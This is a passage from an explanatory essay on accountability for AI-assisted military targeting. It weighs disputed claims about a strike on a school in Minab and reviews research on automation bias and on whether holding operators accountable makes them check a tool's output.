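| American forces carried out the strike | Preliminary finding by Pentagon investigators, as reported by The New York Times |
| Intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school | Preliminary assessment by Central Command, as reported by Klare |
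| An AI-generated target list included the school, without adequate human supervision | Alleged, with no published finding to confirm it |
| Human error was the likely cause, and new technology was not | Statement by unnamed officials to The New York Times |

The last two claims could both be true. Klare reports both and concludes that AI's role is unclear. A person might have failed to update a map, software might have used that map to produce a list, and another person might have approved the list without noticing the mistake. "Human error" would then be accurate but would omit the software's role in spreading the mistake.

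The lawmakers are asking for traceability rather than explanation. Nobody needs to understand a neural network to find out whether a target came from Maven, who approved it and which map that person saw. If the system's logs are complete, investigators should be able to answer these questions quickly, even if the answer is that AI was not involved. A later explanation cannot make up for missing records.

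Answering for a decision also requires staff. Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper that, as he understood it, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Such cuts would leave fewer people to catch such errors or account for them afterwards, though this does not show that the cuts contributed to the strike.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments on workload and time pressure support that concern. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented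 the Pentagon. The hearing could therefore test the general argument about speed and approval, but it could not settle what happened in Minab.

### Whether accountability makes operators check

If operators know they will have to justify their decisions, they may check more of a tool's output. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how often people fail to check when nothing is at stake. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, about half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the 6 events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions, although they knew the instruments contradicting it were always accurate.

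These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, believing it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Their low trust did not make them check the aid, perhaps because they had no particular reason to make the effort. The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses in 100.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested the effect of accountability directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had not flagged and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

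The result does not transfer easily to professionals. In the 1998 simulator study, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Telling pilots this may have changed little because they already expect to answer for their mistakes.

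In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed. Requiring two people to sign each recommendation may therefore show an investigator who was responsible without giving the commander any extra protection, unless each person checks the recommendation separately.

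Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that people who must answer for a decision think more carefully mainly when they learn this before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience wants to hear. An operator whose commander has already said that he wants the quarry struck may put her effort into defending the tool's recommendation instead of testing it. A commander can partly avoid this by withholding his own view until he has asked her what she checked.

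The extra checks take time. Suppose accountability raises the share of outputs that an operator checks from 50% to 90%, each check takes 20 seconds, the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and a check catches 80% of errors. For every 100 outputs, the operator spends 800 more seconds checking and catches 1.6 more errors, or about eight minutes per extra error caught. Most commanders would accept that delay for a list of targets due the next day, but in an air defence cabin the same checks could let a missile through.

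A unit also holds its operators to account through what it measures. If superiors record only how quickly an operator answers each recommendation, she can improve her figures by checking less, and she will have to explain every delay but none of the checks she skipped. If they also recorded what she checked, she could defend both slow and fast decisions.
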